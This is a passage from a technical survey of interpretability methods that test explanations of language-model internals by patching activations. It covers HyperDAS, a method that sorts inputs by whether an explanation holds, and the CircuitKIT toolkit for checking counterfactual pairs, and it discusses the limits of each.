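HyperDAS trains a second network that takes a description of the concept, such as "the country of a city", and selects which tokens and which part of their vectors to patch. On an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, it scored 84.7 on average, compared with 76.0 for an earlier method that always patched the last token of the name. Sun and colleagues report that one epoch of training took about 2.4 times as much computation.

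The average can still be misleading, so the two scores are more informative separately. A patch that never changes anything would score 0 for cause and 100 for isolation, which averages to 50. One version of HyperDAS scored 54.8 with nearly as lopsided a result. On average, it changed the intended attribute only 12% of the time and left the others alone 98% of the time.

A method that learns where to patch can also exploit pairs of this kind. The second network could detect that the base input asks for the field of study, then patch an effective location only when the field is also the target. It would pass both tests without locating either attribute. Sun and colleagues prevented this by hiding the words in the base input that name the attribute. They warn that a sufficiently powerful method could still steer the model towards the expected answer instead of finding information the model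 already uses.

This policy detects patches that are too broad, which a test with only answer-changing pairs would miss. But it covers only the listed attributes. A patch for "field of study" could also alter nationality, and the test would not show it unless nationality was listed.

### Sorting inputs by whether the explanation holds

An average score may hide that an explanation works perfectly on some inputs and fails on others. In *Bucketing the Good Apples*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) separate the two groups of inputs.

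1. Keep only the inputs that the model answers correctly.
2. Choose an internal vector, or part of one, that seems to represent the variable in the explanation.
3. For every pair of inputs, patch in both directions and link the inputs if the explanation predicts both results. Then search for a large group in which at least 98% of the possible links exist.
4. Train a classifier to predict which new inputs belong to that group, and check what distinguishes them.

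Every input serves as a counterfactual for all the others, so the researcher doesn't have to design matched pairs.

In a small logic task, the right answer was "(o₁ and o₂) or o₃". A vector that seemed to hold the final answer passed 78% of the tests. Sorting the inputs showed that this explanation held when "o₁ and o₂" was false, in which case the answer is o₃. This revealed that the vector held o₃, the variable missing from the explanation, rather than the final answer.

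Li and colleagues also studied how a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model answers a question such as "Who filled a cup?" after reading ten statements about different people. They tested the explanation that the model stores the position of the relevant statement and uses it to look up the name. Only 24% of input pairs passed in both directions. The explanation held mainly when the relevant statement was one of the first three or the last, and mostly failed for the six in between. They then used a classifier based on the model's internal features to identify a group of new inputs on which the explanation passed 98% of the tests.

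A third result needs more caution. Li and colleagues tested a part of a Llama model's vectors that was supposed to hold a city's main language. It passed only 14.3% of tests overall, but about 98% within a group of English-speaking cities and within a group of Spanish-speaking ones. Li and colleagues treat this as a failure of the method that located the language. But a high score within a group can be uninformative. Replacing one English-speaking city's language with another's should leave the answer as "English", so a patch that did nothing would also pass. Counting only pairs for which the explanation predicts a change would avoid this problem.

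The number of patches also grows quickly with the number of inputs. 1,000 inputs form 499,500 pairs, and patching each pair in both directions takes 999,000 runs for a single variable. Finding the largest fully linked group is computationally hard, so Li and colleagues use an approximate search. They note that the method needs a task and an explanation to start from, and that their experiments mostly involve explanations with one variable.

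Sorting the inputs helps researchers find where an explanation fails, whereas a worst-case search may return only a few extreme examples. But researchers may keep narrowing the claim until it fits. The classifier partly guards against this, because it must label the favourable inputs before anyone patches them.

### Automatic checks on the pairs

Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe CircuitKIT, a software library that checks pairs of texts before a researcher uses computing time on them. The checks include whether the two texts have the same number of tokens, whether each answer is a single token, and whether the model answers correctly often enough. CircuitKIT then rates the dataset green, yellow or red and suggests fixes.

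The library can also generate counterfactuals. Some of its edits should change the answer, such as replacing a named person or place with another of the same type. Others should preserve it, such as paraphrasing the input or adding an irrelevant sentence. If a researcher tries to find a circuit with answer-preserving edits, the library gives a warning or an error, because the original and edited inputs provide no difference in the answer to trace.

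These checks take little effort and should prevent many wasted experiments. But they mostly concern the form of the pairs, and a well-formed pair can still be confounded. For example, "The key" and "The keys" could pass every check, even though the subject is also the nearest noun. By default, the library also discards pairs with unequal token counts, which tends to remove rare words and heavier edits.

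CircuitKIT also includes part of a cross-test. It finds a circuit with one set of pairs, then tests it with several other kinds of edit and reports the score for each. This corresponds to a single row of the invented table. The circuits from C and D both do badly outside their own tests, so their rows don't show which circuit is narrower and which may be an artefact. Only the columns distinguish them, because the circuits from A and B work in C's test but not in D's. With the edits Seth and colleagues provide, a researcher could go further by using another answer-changing edit to find a second circuit, then testing it on the original pairs.
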